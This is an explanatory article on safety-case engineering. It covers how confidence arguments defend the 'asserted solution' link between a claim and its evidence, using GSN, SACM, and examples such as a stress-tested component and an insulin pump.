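# The Confidence Argument for an Asserted Solution in Safety Cases

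## Safety cases, evidence and the asserted solution

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, railway signalling, submarine propulsion and air traffic control, usually so that a regulator or customer can decide whether to accept the system. Every safety case ultimately rests on documents such as reports of tests, inspections and analyses. When engineers cite one of these documents to support a claim, they also assert, often without writing it down, that the document is good enough for that claim. They call the document a "solution" and the assertion an "asserted solution".

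A confidence argument for an asserted solution gives the reasons for believing that assertion. The idea took its present form in 2011, when *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* proposed dividing the safety case into one argument about the system and a second about why anyone should believe the first. Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly at the University of York wrote the paper with John Knight and Patrick Graydon at the University of Virginia.

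### What a safety case has to do

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) says a safety case has to convey "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument". The words "acceptably" and "context" in Kelly's definition matter as much. Nobody can build an absolutely safe system, so engineers have to show that the risk is tolerable by some stated standard. Context matters because almost anything is dangerous if used in the wrong way, which Kelly illustrates by inviting readers to argue that an ordinary house brick is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", a phrase from its 2007 standard that remains in its online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024).

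Regulators used to publish detailed rules, such as construction codes, and an operator claimed safety by meeting them. Kelly traces the shift to requiring a safety argument to several serious accidents, including the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail disaster, both in 1988. The designers and operators were not ignorant of safety, and some standards existed, but they had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly. The standards that followed required the operator to make the safety argument and the regulator to judge it.

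Many operators responded by producing a lot of documentation. Kelly found, from his own reviews of safety cases and talks with other practitioners, that companies often supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how individual failures combine into an accident) but hardly explained how these related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. In his view, a company could have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. A safety case needs both evidence and an argument that explains how the evidence supports the safety objectives.

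Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" when the same kind of document covers properties other than safety, such as security or availability.

### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to make such arguments visible by drawing them as diagrams of labelled shapes and arrows. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the definition. The current version is the third, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The standard's running example is an argument about a fictional factory press, and the table follows one branch of it from top to bottom.

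| Element | Shape | Content in the press example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | The press is acceptably safe to operate within the Whatford plant |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue by addressing every identified operating hazard |
| Context | Rounded box | The list of identified operating hazards |
| Goal | Rectangle | The hazard "operator hands trapped by press drive machinery" is sufficiently mitigated |
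| Goal | Rectangle | A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts |
| Goal | Rectangle | The design of the press provides adequate protection features |
| Solution | Circle | Inspection report |

A goal is a claim that can be true or false. A strategy explains how a goal follows from the goals beneath it, much as a note between two lines of algebra explains the step. Context specifies what the words in a goal or strategy refer to, such as which hazards count as "identified" in this example. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. The full example also includes two other hazards, a second strategy about compliance with regulations, and a goal that the press will halt if someone tampers with the cage. SCSC leaves that goal unfinished to show that some claims need more argument than others.

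In GSN, a "solution" is an item of evidence that supports a goal. The term misleads almost everyone at first, because engineers ordinarily use it for the measure that fixes a problem, such as a cage that keeps hands from being trapped in a press. In GSN, the presence of the cage is a claim about the press, so it belongs in a goal, and the inspection report is the solution. Similarly, "The backup pump restores flow when the main pump fails" is a goal, and the report of the changeover tests is the solution. The usage makes sense if one thinks of the goal as a problem and the evidence as what solves it.

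SCSC also requires a solution's label to be a noun phrase, because a solution contains no claim. Its circle can be labelled "Inspection report" but not "the inspector found no defects". So the judgement that the report is good enough for a particular goal must belong to the arrow between the goal and the circle.

### Three kinds of assertion

SCSC states that the notation records what the author asserts, and that using it does not make the argument true. Drawing an arrow therefore asserts a connection without proving it. Hawkins and colleagues sorted these assertions into three kinds.

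An *asserted inference* links a claim to the claims beneath it. In one example, the top goal is that a system is acceptably safe to operate, and the two goals below it are that hazard 1 and hazard 2 have been dealt with. The safety case's author asserts that the two lower goals, if true, are enough to establish the top one. They might not be enough, because each hazard could pose a tolerable risk while the two together pose an intolerable one, or the measure against one could make the other worse. Some inferences in a safety case are deductive, so true premises guarantee the conclusion, but most are inductive, which means the author asserts only that if the premises are probably true, the conclusion probably is too.

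An *asserted context* links a goal or a strategy to background information. For example, an engineer arguing that a piece of equipment is safe might refer to a list of its failure modes (the ways it can break down). By attaching the list, the engineer asserts that it is appropriate for the equipment's application and operating conditions. A list written for a machine in a dry warehouse may omit failures that salt water causes when the same machine is used at sea.

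An *asserted solution* links a claim to evidence. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a stress test. The goal is "Stress testing of component demonstrates that defined operating forces can be tolerated", and the solution beneath it is the set of stress testing results for the component. The arrow between them represents the assertion that these results are good enough to show that the component can take the forces it will meet. To accept this, a reader needs to know that this type of stress testing is adequate for the claim and that the testers followed the procedure faithfully. A component that survived one steady load in a properly run test may still fail from fatigue if it vibrates in service. The results would also be weak evidence if the test was well chosen but the technician skipped half of it.

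According to Hawkins and colleagues, the writer of a safety argument asserts that the evidence is sufficient to *support* the claim. SCSC's standard has a stronger reading, that the evidence is sufficient to *establish the truth* of the claim. If that wording is taken literally, few test reports could meet it, since a finite number of tests leaves some conditions untested. The weaker reading fits practice better, and it also fits the view of Hawkins and colleagues that engineers can demonstrate the assertions in a safety argument with certainty only in very few situations.

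Engineers often cite several pieces of evidence for one goal. SCSC then treats the arrows as a single, indivisible relationship, so an engineer who cites a stress test and a fatigue analysis asserts that the two together are enough, but not necessarily that either is enough alone. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, calls the same link "AssertedEvidence" in its *SACM Argumentation Metamodel*, a common data model for assurance cases.

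### Gaps in knowledge, and an argument about them

The circle that represents test results in a safety case diagram looks the same whether or not the testing went well. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways test results may fail to support the claim above them. The test cases may miss part of the safety requirements or exercise too little of the program. The test oracle, which is used to judge whether each output is correct, may be faulty. Testers may stray from the procedure or accidentally test a different version of the software. The results may be corrupted between collection and analysis.

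Hawkins and colleagues call any gap in knowledge that rules out complete confidence an *assurance deficit*. A safety case can have a deficit even when nothing is wrong with the system. For example, if nobody recorded the serial number of the component tested on the stress rig, the testers may have had the right part, and it may be amply strong, but the reader of the safety case cannot tell. Hawkins and colleagues assume that every safety case contains deficits, and they ask engineers to identify, acknowledge and manage them until overall confidence is acceptable.

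The standard definition of assurance is similar. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the second edition of the vocabulary standard 15026-1, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Engineers therefore need grounds that justify their confidence. A note to the definition adds that assurance is always about a claim, so nobody can vouch for a test report without specifying the claim it is meant to support. A stress-test report may give excellent grounds for a claim about steady loads but almost none for a claim about twenty years of vibration.

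Hawkins and colleagues proposed dividing a safety case's argument into two parts. The *safety argument*, which SCSC now calls the risk argument, contains the claims about the system and its hazards, along with the evidence cited for them. The *confidence argument* contains the reasons for believing the assertions made in the safety argument, including each asserted solution.

### Why they split the argument in two

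Until then, engineers generally put everything into one argument. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the test for including something was often no stricter than "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?" Nearly everything passes that test, including the cage around the drive belts, the inspector's training record and the minutes of the design review.

Arguments built this way grew large and had no obvious stopping point. Authors included material "just in case" without explaining its relevance, while material the argument needed got lost in the volume. Claims about hazards were mixed with claims about paperwork, which made it hard to trace how a given element related to any actual risk. Authors had trouble seeing whether either kind of argument was complete. Reviewers were affected more, because the volume hid the weak points they were looking for.

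The remedy was to restrict what the safety argument may contain. Every goal must be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties, and everything in the argument must play a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. Test reports and other products of development may appear only as solutions or as context. "A safety cage surrounds the drive belts" therefore belongs in the safety argument, while "A qualified inspector checked the cage" is a claim about the inspection and goes into the confidence argument, attached to the particular arrow it helps justify. General reassurance that nobody can connect to a specific assertion stays out of both arguments.

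The hazard list shows how the change affects a real diagram. In their first, undivided example, Hawkins and colleagues write "All hazards are completely and correctly identified" as an assumption, which in GSN is a statement deliberately left unsupported. This is a large assumption because a missing hazard could invalidate the whole case. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which restates the method and adds a third argument about conformance with standards, drops the assumption once a confidence argument supports the hazard list. The author now has to give reasons for believing that the list is complete and correct.

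Hawkins and colleagues offer only their own preliminary experience, without measurements, as evidence that the split helps. They found that the arguments became clearer and the core safety argument shorter.

Their stress-testing example also fits poorly with their own rule. Read strictly, the goal "Stress testing of component demonstrates that..." is a claim about the testing. "The component tolerates the defined operating forces" would follow the rule. The original goal already contains the judgement that the test demonstrates something, so the arrow adds little. With the reworded goal, the asserted solution covers the whole step from results on a rig to strength in service, and a confidence argument can address that step.

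SCSC's 2021 publications give conflicting advice here. Its guidance repeats the rule that all claims in the risk argument be about the system, but its GSN standard recommends that the goal directly above a solution assert a property of the evidence itself. For the stress test, that goal might be "the report records no failure at the rated force". An engineer who follows the rule strictly would have to move that goal into the confidence argument.

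## The structure of the confidence argument

Hawkins and colleagues wrote an argument pattern for defending an asserted solution, such as the assertion that stress-test results are good enough for the goal "The component tolerates the defined operating forces". An argument pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets, which a safety case author fills in for a particular case. The top claim of this pattern is that sufficient confidence exists in the asserted solution, and the author completes it by naming the evidence and where it appears in the safety argument.

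Two claims, numbered CC10 and CC20 in the diagram, support the top claim. CC10 is that there is sufficient confidence that the evidence is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws such as a falsified log. CC20 is that there is sufficient confidence that the evidence is appropriate to use here, meaning fit to support this particular claim. Evidence can be free from flaws and still not be appropriate. Each claim has a context box beside it, where the author has to list the attributes that make evidence trustworthy (CC10) or appropriate (CC20).

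CC10 and CC20 each rest on three further claims. Together, these should satisfy a sceptical reader that the assertion has good grounds, that the author has found the doubts about it, and that the remaining doubts are no cause for concern. The table applies these claims to the stress test, using illustrative entries because Hawkins and colleagues did not fill in the pattern for that example.

| Claim | Trustworthiness (under CC10) | Appropriateness (under CC20) |
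|---|---|---|
| Credible support exists | CC11: the rig's calibration certificate; a signed log with the component's serial number | CC21: an analysis showing that the rig loads the component as the machine does |
| The author has identified the assurance deficits | CC12: a review of the test from choice of sample to final report, listing where errors could enter | CC22: a comparison of rig and service conditions, listing every difference |
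| The residual deficits are acceptable | CC13: reasons for tolerating a ten-minute gap in the log | CC23: reasons for tolerating a test at room temperature only |

### What would support each claim

The claims about credible support (CC11 and CC21) mostly concern the development work. Hawkins and colleagues mention the properties of test plans, development tools and configuration management systems, which track the current version of each item. The author keeps dividing a claim into smaller ones until "no reasonable observer would deny" that the item cited is positive evidence for it. This test tells the author when to stop, but weak evidence can meet it. A calibration certificate that expired last month passes because it is still some evidence that the rig measured force correctly. The pattern therefore depends heavily on the claims about deficits, where the expired certificate should appear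 as a doubt.

Nobody can prove that they have thought of every doubt, so the best support for CC12 and CC22 is a record of a competent search for doubts. Hawkins and colleagues ask authors to identify them "as completely as practicable" and expect the argument's structure to make authors consider weaknesses systematically, but they give no search procedure. An author could cite a structured review, preferably by someone who did not run the test.

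They also explain that the list of deficits provides a starting point for the search for counter-evidence, which could otherwise go on forever. A deficit is a place where nobody has looked, and looking there may reveal evidence for or against the assertion. Their example is a program that should always return a value. An infinite loop would prevent that, and control flow analysis, which traces the paths a program can take through its code, might reveal one. If nobody has done the analysis, its absence is the deficit, and a loop, if there is one, is the counter-evidence. The author should then ask how likely the analysis would be to find a loop.

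For CC13 and CC23, the author argues individually that each residual deficit is acceptable. The pattern provides one claim that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, and another that the safety argument has low sensitivity to the deficit, so the rest of the argument would suffer little if the doubt proved justified. The diagram requires at least one of these claims, whereas the accompanying text calls for both. The difference matters when counter-evidence is unlikely but would severely damage the safety argument, because an author who follows the diagram could accept the deficit without discussing that damage.

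### Why trustworthiness and appropriateness have separate branches

According to Hawkins and colleagues, the integrity of evidence is generally easier to argue for than its appropriateness, and a pattern that includes both makes authors pay attention to both. For the stress test, a competent laboratory already keeps calibration certificates and signed logs for its own purposes, so the author only has to collect them. Deciding whether a test under steady load on a rig is good evidence of performance under twenty years of vibration in service takes engineering judgement, and perhaps new analysis. In an undivided argument, a thick file of laboratory records could make the evidence look well defended even if nobody had considered vibration. With separate branches, the reader can see that there is nothing under CC20.

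The wording of the claims suggests another advantage, which the paper does not mention. CC10 refers to the asserted solution alone, while CC20 refers to the asserted solution at a particular point in the argument. A report's suitability as evidence depends on the claim it supports, but whether it was falsified does not. An author who cites the same report under three goals could therefore write one trustworthiness argument and three appropriateness arguments.

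The wording is less careful lower in the pattern, where CC11 and CC21 are identical. A reader can tell only from their positions that one concerns the integrity of the evidence and the other its fitness for the claim. Users of the pattern would benefit from rewording both.

### The simpler pattern for an inference

An asserted inference, which links a claim to the claims beneath it, has only one set of three confidence claims: credible support exists for the truth of the inference (CC1), the author has identified the deficits (CC2), and the residual deficits are acceptable (CC3). According to the SCSC guidance, this is because an inference involves no artefact that anybody could corrupt or falsify. A solution or context element refers to an artefact, such as a report or a hazard list, so the author also has to consider whether that artefact is trustworthy.

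Some inferences need very little defence. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical insulin pump, and they divide the risk of excess insulin at mealtimes into infusions that the patient commanded and infusions that the patient did not. They remark that this could be called a tautology. If every infusion is one or the other, the inference leaves nothing out, and the remaining doubt is about the definitions, which are an asserted context. For example, some modern pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and a careless definition may not settle whether an infusion caused by an attacker counts as commanded.

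The paper moves too quickly over the main inference in the pump example, from the mitigation of each hazard to the safety of the whole pump. It says the confidence argument for this inference is simple to construct because safety engineers widely accept the strategy of arguing over hazards. That acceptance is credible support in the sense of CC1, but it does not address doubts about this particular pump. Two of the hazards are low blood sugar and high blood sugar, and a feature that stops the insulin to prevent low blood sugar can cause high blood sugar if it stops the insulin for too long. An author filling in CC2 would have to list that interaction.

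### The insulin pump's design document

The paper's only detailed instance of the solution pattern uses the same pump, but applies the pattern to a context element rather than a solution. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, with five hazards below it: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction to the materials. Hawkins and colleagues attach the pump's design documentation as context. If the documentation is inaccurate, the safety argument may describe a different device from the one in use. A design document can be flawed or misapplied just as a test report can, so they adapted the solution pattern to it. They discuss three doubts.

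| Doubt | Branch | Why counter-evidence is unlikely | Why sensitivity is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word processor corrupted the document | Trustworthiness | Nobody has reported deficiencies in the tool | Testing and analysis of the pump as built would reveal an error in the document |
| The safety case refers to the wrong version of the document | Trustworthiness | No argument given | No argument given |
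| A patient altered the pump, so it no longer matches the document | Appropriateness | Patients are generally responsible, and there are no reports of tampering | The pump's own consistency checks would very probably detect tampering and raise an alarm |

The arguments about counter-evidence depend on an absence of reports, which is informative only if people would notice the problem and report it. Users of a popular word processor would probably notice missing pages and complain, but they might not notice one altered digit. Patients who have modified their own pumps have an obvious reason not to report problems, so the absence of reports is weaker evidence in their case.

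The arguments about sensitivity are better, but they hold only under certain conditions. Testing reveals a mismatch between the pump and the document only if some test exercises the affected feature, so a wrong threshold for a rare alarm might go undetected through the whole test programme. The consistency checks help only if they still work after the patient's alteration. The claim that they work at all is a claim about the pump, so the safety argument has to support it with separate evidence. In both cases the confidence argument relies on part of the safety argument it is meant to defend, which is legitimate as long as that part does not depend on the same document.

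In the example, Hawkins and colleagues develop only the claims about residual deficits, which correspond to CC13 and CC23 in the pattern, and say that an author would complete the rest in a suitable way. They list three doubts without explaining how they found them, and they give no example of credible support.

SCSC reworked the example in its August 2021 guidance and changed several of the doubts. It replaced the word processor with a commercial modelling tool, and the new reply was that nobody had reported significant deficiencies in the tool and that someone would inspect the design models by hand. It also added a doubt under trustworthiness, that the engineer who wrote the document was inexperienced, and answered it with an independent review. These replies are partly measures to reduce a doubt rather than reasons to tolerate it. An independent review would serve equally well as credible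 support under CC11, so the claims are not clearly distinct in practice.

SCSC's guidance also moved the doubt about versions from trustworthiness to appropriateness and answered it with evidence of an effective configuration control process. SCSC's GSN standard, published three months earlier, had kept it under trustworthiness. The later choice seems better for this example, because an old version of a design document may accurately record an old design, and the mistake is then citing it for the current pump. However, a test report that names version 5 of a program when the testers ran version 4 is false, and would mislead anyone who cited it for any purpose. Including the doubt somewhere matters more than choosing the right branch for it, and the main danger is that whoever writes each branch assumes the other one covers it.

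### Where the argument attaches

Readers of the safety argument need to know which assertions have a confidence argument, so Hawkins and colleagues mark each one with an assurance claim point (ACP), a small black rectangle on the relevant link with a name beside it. For the stress test, the ACP is on the arrow between the goal and the circle for the test results, and the whole pattern, including both branches, is attached to that ACP.

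This position suits appropriateness, because appropriateness concerns how the evidence relates to the goal. It suits trustworthiness less well, because a fault such as a falsified log is in the evidence itself. SCSC added ACPs to GSN in the third version of the standard, in 2021, and allowed them in two positions. An ACP on the link leads to the argument that the evidence is appropriate, and an ACP on the evidence element leads to the argument that it is trustworthy. In the standard's version of the pump example, ACP.A1a is on the link between the goal and the design document, and ACP.A1b is on the document's box. For the stress test, one ACP square would go on the arrow and another on the circle.

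The standard permits an ACP only on elements that refer to an artefact, such as solutions and context. Slides introducing the new version, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), also listed assumptions and justifications. The narrower rule makes more sense because an assumption is a statement with no document behind it to distrust.

The name beside the square indicates where to find the confidence argument. SCSC allows the argument to be a goal in the same diagram, a paragraph of accompanying text, or a goal in a separate module of the safety case. In the last case, the author adds the module's name in square brackets, as in "ACP1[Confidence]". For a simple assertion, a paragraph may be easier to read than a diagram with nine claims.

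When several items of evidence support one goal, SCSC requires a single ACP to cover all the links, because it treats them as one relationship. There, the author can concede that a stress test covers only steady loads, provided that the fatigue analysis cited with it covers vibration. Each document can have its own flaws, so the author would put a separate ACP on each circle to address trustworthiness. For an inference that passes through a strategy, SCSC places the ACP above the strategy and advises against marking a single arrow below the strategy, because the meaning would be ambiguous.

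A drawback of the divided notation is that an author can mark one of the two positions and forget the other. The 2011 pattern drew both branches partly so that the author filling it in would see them together. SCSC's guidance permits marking only one, since it says that an argument for the trustworthiness of an artefact "may also be necessary" and that not every assertion needs an ACP.

In the pump example, the diagram in the GSN standard has nine ACPs, one for the inference and two for each of the four context elements. The diagram in the guidance has seven, because the definitions of terms and the details of patients and environments have only one each. This is reasonable for the definitions but more worrying for the patient details. Hawkins and colleagues wanted confidence that these details were accurately documented, while the guidance covers only whether they are appropriate for the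 intended use. A description could concern the right group of patients and still contain errors.

### A claim about an assertion in SACM

The Object Management Group (OMG) maintains a common data model, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), so that engineers can move safety cases from one vendor's software tool to another's. The introduction to version 2.2 (OMG, 2022) treats links between claims as assertions that may need supporting arguments of their own.

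The mechanism for this is the *metaclaim*, a claim about an assertion. In version 2.3 of the metamodel, OMG lets any assertion have any number of metaclaims, and its example of a metaclaim's subject is confidence in the assertion. Claims are assertions, and so are the links between elements, including the AssertedEvidence link that corresponds to an asserted solution.

Representing the stress test in SACM would take four elements: a reference to the test results (an ArtifactReference), the claim that the component tolerates the defined forces, an AssertedEvidence link connecting the two, and a claim that sufficient confidence exists in that link, recorded as the link's metaclaim. Since a metaclaim is an ordinary claim, the author can support it with CC10, CC20 and everything below them. SACM does not prescribe any of those lower claims. A tool that reads the file can identify a claim as being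 about the link, but cannot determine from this alone whether anyone has considered trustworthiness.

In SACM 2.3 the evidence reference is not an assertion, as the class hierarchy reproduced in OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF* confirms, so it cannot have a metaclaim. A GSN ACP on the arrow translates directly into a metaclaim on the link, but an ACP on the circle therefore has no direct equivalent. The simplest workaround is to attach the trustworthiness argument to the link as well, where Hawkins and colleagues put it in 2011.

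The next version of the specification may drop the metaclaim. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), the specification's official page, lists 2.3 as the current formal version and 2.4 as a beta dated September 2026. In draft mark-up for 2.4, which appears in OMG's *Annex C*, Robert Martin of the research organisation MITRE replaces the metaclaim with a "subject". A claim would then point to whatever it is about, which can be any element in the model, whereas in 2.3 an assertion points to the claims about it. For example, an author could write "This log is trustworthy" and name the evidence reference as its subject.

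In either form, a metaclaim could have a metaclaim of its own. This matters in practice because a confidence argument also cites evidence, and each citation is another asserted solution that someone could ask to have defended. SCSC ends the series with a rule that claims in the confidence argument should address only elements of the risk argument or of the conformance argument, which shows that the case meets a standard. For credible support, Hawkins and colleagues stop at evidence that no reasonable observer would dismiss, which makes the rule easier to accept. An author who cites a calibration certificate does not normally have to prove that it is genuine. If forgery is a real possibility, the author can list it as a deficit in the existing confidence argument without starting another one.

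### Joining the fragments into one argument

A large safety case may have hundreds of ACPs, each with its own fragment of confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues assemble the fragments under a single claim that the safety case demonstrates sufficient confidence in the safety argument. Three claims support it, one for each type of assertion, and they cover all the asserted inferences, solutions and contexts.

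They warn that the overall argument involves more than collecting the fragments, just as the risk from a whole system involves more than the risk from each hazard. An author may accept a deficit in one place because evidence elsewhere makes up for it, as with the word processor and the pump tests, so someone has to check these trade-offs across the whole argument. Suppose that an engineer accepts a weakness in the stress test because the fatigue analysis also supports the goal, and a colleague accepts a weakness in the fatigue analysis because of the stress test. Each fragment is correct, because the safety argument has low sensitivity to either deficit alone. But if both doubts are justified, the goal has no sound support left, and a reviewer could not see this from either fragment alone.

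Separate lines of evidence may also share an underlying deficit. Hawkins and colleagues call this a common mode of failure in the argument, by analogy with a single fault that disables both a machine and its backup. For example, the stress test and the fatigue analysis might use the same estimate of the forces on the component in service. If that estimate is too low, the component can pass both and still break.

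Suppose, for illustration, that the test and the analysis each have a 5 per cent chance of being misleading. If the causes are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But suppose that errors in the shared estimate of the forces account for 3 of the 5 percentage points in each case. Both mislead whenever the estimate is wrong, so the chance that both do is at least 3 per cent, which is twelve times as high. Each still has only a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, so a reviewer who reads the fragments one by one would not notice the increase.

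Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to look for shared deficits but offer no pattern or procedure for finding them. SCSC repeated the advice in almost the same words ten years later, again without a method. Authors could collect the deficits from all the fragments in one list and look for any data, tool, person or assumption that appears more than once. This is easier when the deficits are named specifically, for example as "the 2019 load survey" rather than "uncertainty in the loads", which could mean different things in two fragments.

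This depends on the fragments existing, but Hawkins and colleagues concede that writing one for every assertion in a large safety case may be impractical. They suggest giving priority to the assertions behind the most significant reductions in risk. SCSC adds unusual assertions and those in which confidence is hard to demonstrate, and leaves the others without an ACP. Both warn authors to be careful about what they omit, and shared deficits are a good reason for the warning. The load survey behind the stress test and the fatigue analysis would probably appear in the safety argument as a routine context element attached to several goals. An author following these criteria could easily leave it without an ACP, and then nobody would have to record any doubts about it.

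## Trustworthy evidence and appropriate evidence

Hawkins and colleagues leave safety case authors to list the attributes that make evidence trustworthy or appropriate, and give them little help with either. They compare trustworthiness, or freedom from flaws, to what lawyers call the integrity of evidence. They define appropriate evidence only as evidence that suits the claim it supports.

If we assume that every statement in a test report is true, the doubts that disappear are about trustworthiness and the doubts that remain are about appropriateness. Suppose a laboratory reports that component 1147 carried its rated force on the rig for an hour. If this is true, nobody invented the log or mixed up the parts, but we could still doubt whether the component would withstand vibration in service.

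### Sorting the six testing failures

Hawkins and colleagues list six testing failures but do not say whether each one affects the trustworthiness or the appropriateness of the evidence. The table sorts the failures by whether they would still matter if the report were true, and adds the circumstances in which each would affect the other property.

| Failure | Property it usually affects | When it affects the other property |
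|---|---|---|
| Test cases miss part of the safety requirements | Appropriateness | The testers reported that the cases cover every requirement |
| The tests exercise too little of the program | Appropriateness | The testers overstated the coverage |
| The test oracle is faulty | Trustworthiness | The testers reported only that the oracle accepted the outputs |
| Testers do not follow the procedure | Trustworthiness | The testers described what they did instead |
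| Testers run a different version | Trustworthiness | The testers named the version they ran |
| Results become corrupted before analysis | Trustworthiness | The testers noticed, and listed the results they lost |

Most of the difficulty comes from what the testers write down. If they hide a departure from the procedure or fail to notice it, the report is false. If they record it, the report is still true, but the test they ran may not be good enough for the claim.

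The faulty oracle is the hardest defect to classify as a problem of trustworthiness or appropriateness. Suppose a train has to stop within 500 metres, but the oracle accepts any distance up to 600, and in some test runs the train stopped between 500 and 600. A report that all 400 outputs were correct would then be false, while a report that the oracle accepted them all would be true but poor evidence that the train stops in time. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, treat a wrongly defined expected output as a problem of trustworthiness, which fits the usual practice of reporting a test simply as passed or failed.

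Authors have also disagreed about how to classify the wrong version outside the insulin pump example. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues mention it in *Combining Software Evidence* while discussing trustworthiness, whereas Hawkins and Kelly treat it as a question of relevance, although Tim Kelly co-wrote both papers.

Gaps in coverage raise a similar problem. The slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* list the possibility that analysts missed some of the code, alongside misuse of the tool, as a reason to doubt the results of static analysis (examining code without running it). Hawkins and Kelly instead ask whether the coverage is enough for the claim. If the tool skipped a folder, an analyst who writes "no errors in the program" without noticing has made a false report, while one who lists the files that the tool examined has made a true but limited one.

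Authors can make their work easier by asking testers to record exact versions, files and departures from the plan. Once a flaw is recorded, it becomes a known limitation, and the author can argue about whether it matters.

### Why a safety case needs both

Evidence can be flawless but irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. Hawkins and Kelly point out that a fault tree could never be evidence that engineers have identified the hazards. An analyst starts a fault tree from an already identified hazard and works back to its causes, so even a perfect one gives no information about hazards that nobody thought of.

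Relevant evidence can also be worthless if it isn't trustworthy. A test that reproduced twenty years of vibration would be the right kind of evidence for a claim about fatigue, but it wouldn't support the claim if the laboratory made up the results. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues give evidence an assurance level of zero if it applies to the wrong version, or if the tool's faults or limitations undermine it.

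Zero seems right for an invented log, which no added analysis can make usable, but too low for some tests of the wrong version. If version 5 of a braking program differs from version 4 only in the wording of a display message, tests of version 4 still reveal a lot about how version 5 brakes. The author can honestly cite them as tests of version 4 and add an analysis of the change.

### What makes evidence trustworthy

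Hawkins and Kelly define trustworthiness as confidence that an item of evidence "delivers its expected capability". Because weaknesses enter as people produce the evidence, they recommend drawing a simple model of that process, with its inputs, people, tools and written procedure, and asking how each could go wrong. They borrow the method from HAZOP, in which engineers look for hazards by applying guide words such as "less" and "other than" to each part of a design.

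For functional tests, "less" applied to people suggests testers who are not competent enough, and "as well as" suggests developers who also test their own code. "Less" applied to tools suggests a tool so unreliable that it could indicate success when the required function is missing. Guide words applied to the procedure suggest that nobody defined it clearly or that the testers did not follow it. "Other than" applied to test cases suggests that the expected output is itself wrong. The author can turn each possibility into a claim to support, such as that the testers and developers were separate teams. The confidence pattern lacks a search procedure, and this method supplies one for trustworthiness.

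Evidence from a tool still depends on people. A static analysis tool typically lists possible errors for someone to review, and the slides on confidence in evidence include the doubt that the reviewer overlooked a real one. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues consider staff experience and competence, the level of review, and whether anyone has qualified the tool, meaning shown that it is reliable enough for the job. They also consider the faults in the evidence itself, which they call its "buggy-ness".

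SCSC asks that competent and authorised people compile or approve the evidence, that it be under configuration control, and that others be able to verify and audit it. Physical evidence, such as a warning label on a machine, is awkward to audit, so SCSC suggests keeping a record of the process that led to it, or of an inspection.

Most of these attributes describe how people work in general. A competent team with a good procedure makes fewer mistakes, but it may have made one in this test. A direct check, where possible, is usually stronger evidence. For example, an engineer can compare digital fingerprints of the tested and delivered programs, which shows whether the versions match better than a description of the configuration control system does. A second laboratory can also repeat a sample of the tests. Auditability is particularly important because it makes such checks possible, and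 without it a reader can rely only on the team's reputation.

### Vouching for the records

The evidence cited in a confidence argument may itself need defending. For example, an author might support a test report with an audit. Hawkins and Kelly call such support "process evidence". The auditor needs to be competent, so the author might also cite a certificate of competence, which raises the question of whether the body that issued it is trustworthy.

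Hawkins and colleagues let the author end this regress at evidence that no reasonable observer would dismiss. The stopping point therefore depends on agreement, but this rule doesn't specify whose agreement counts. A customer may accept a certificate that a regulator who has seen several forged ones would question. An author who knows who will review the safety case can ask those reviewers early what they will accept.

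SCSC repeats this rule, but elsewhere in the same guidance it sets a stricter one for assertions that have no evidence. Their truth should be self-evident to practitioners in the field. The two rules can lead to different conclusions about the same audit. Practically everyone would agree that a clean audit report is evidence in favour of the test, so the author could stop there under the first rule. But it is not self-evident that the auditor looked carefully, so an author who relied on that without evidence would break the second rule.

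Adding layers of evidence helps only if they come from different sources. If one laboratory writes the log, calibrates the rig and audits its own work, a dishonest manager could falsify all three records. A single calibration certificate from an outside body might be better evidence than all of the laboratory's own records.

### What makes evidence appropriate

Hawkins and Kelly ask two questions about whether evidence is appropriate: whether that type of evidence could support the claim, and whether the particular item does. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Other types of evidence also have limits. The table gives Hawkins and Kelly's assessment for a claim that software always produces a required output.

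| Type of evidence | What it can contribute | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shows that each test case gives the required output | The cases may not trigger every possible output |
| Analysis | Shows that an input will always lead to the expected output | It relies on an accurate model and on assumptions about the hardware |
| Review | Checks for mistakes in the design or code that affect the requirement | It is subjective and cannot directly show that the software meets the requirement |
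| Field experience | Identifies errors that have occurred in use | It may not have exposed every error, and conditions may have differed |

An item of evidence of a suitable type can still be wrong for the claim in several ways, one of which is supporting it only indirectly. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, distinguish evidence by how directly it bears on a safety goal. If the goal is that a program responds in time, an analysis of its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run, is *direct* evidence. Proof that the analysts were competent and that they analysed the program as delivered is *backing* evidence, because it shows that the direct evidence is sound. Years of good service from existing systems can be *reinforcement*, which lets the safety case author extend the direct evidence to a more demanding goal. They give direct evidence the most weight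 and say that a goal at the bottom of the argument normally needs backing evidence too.

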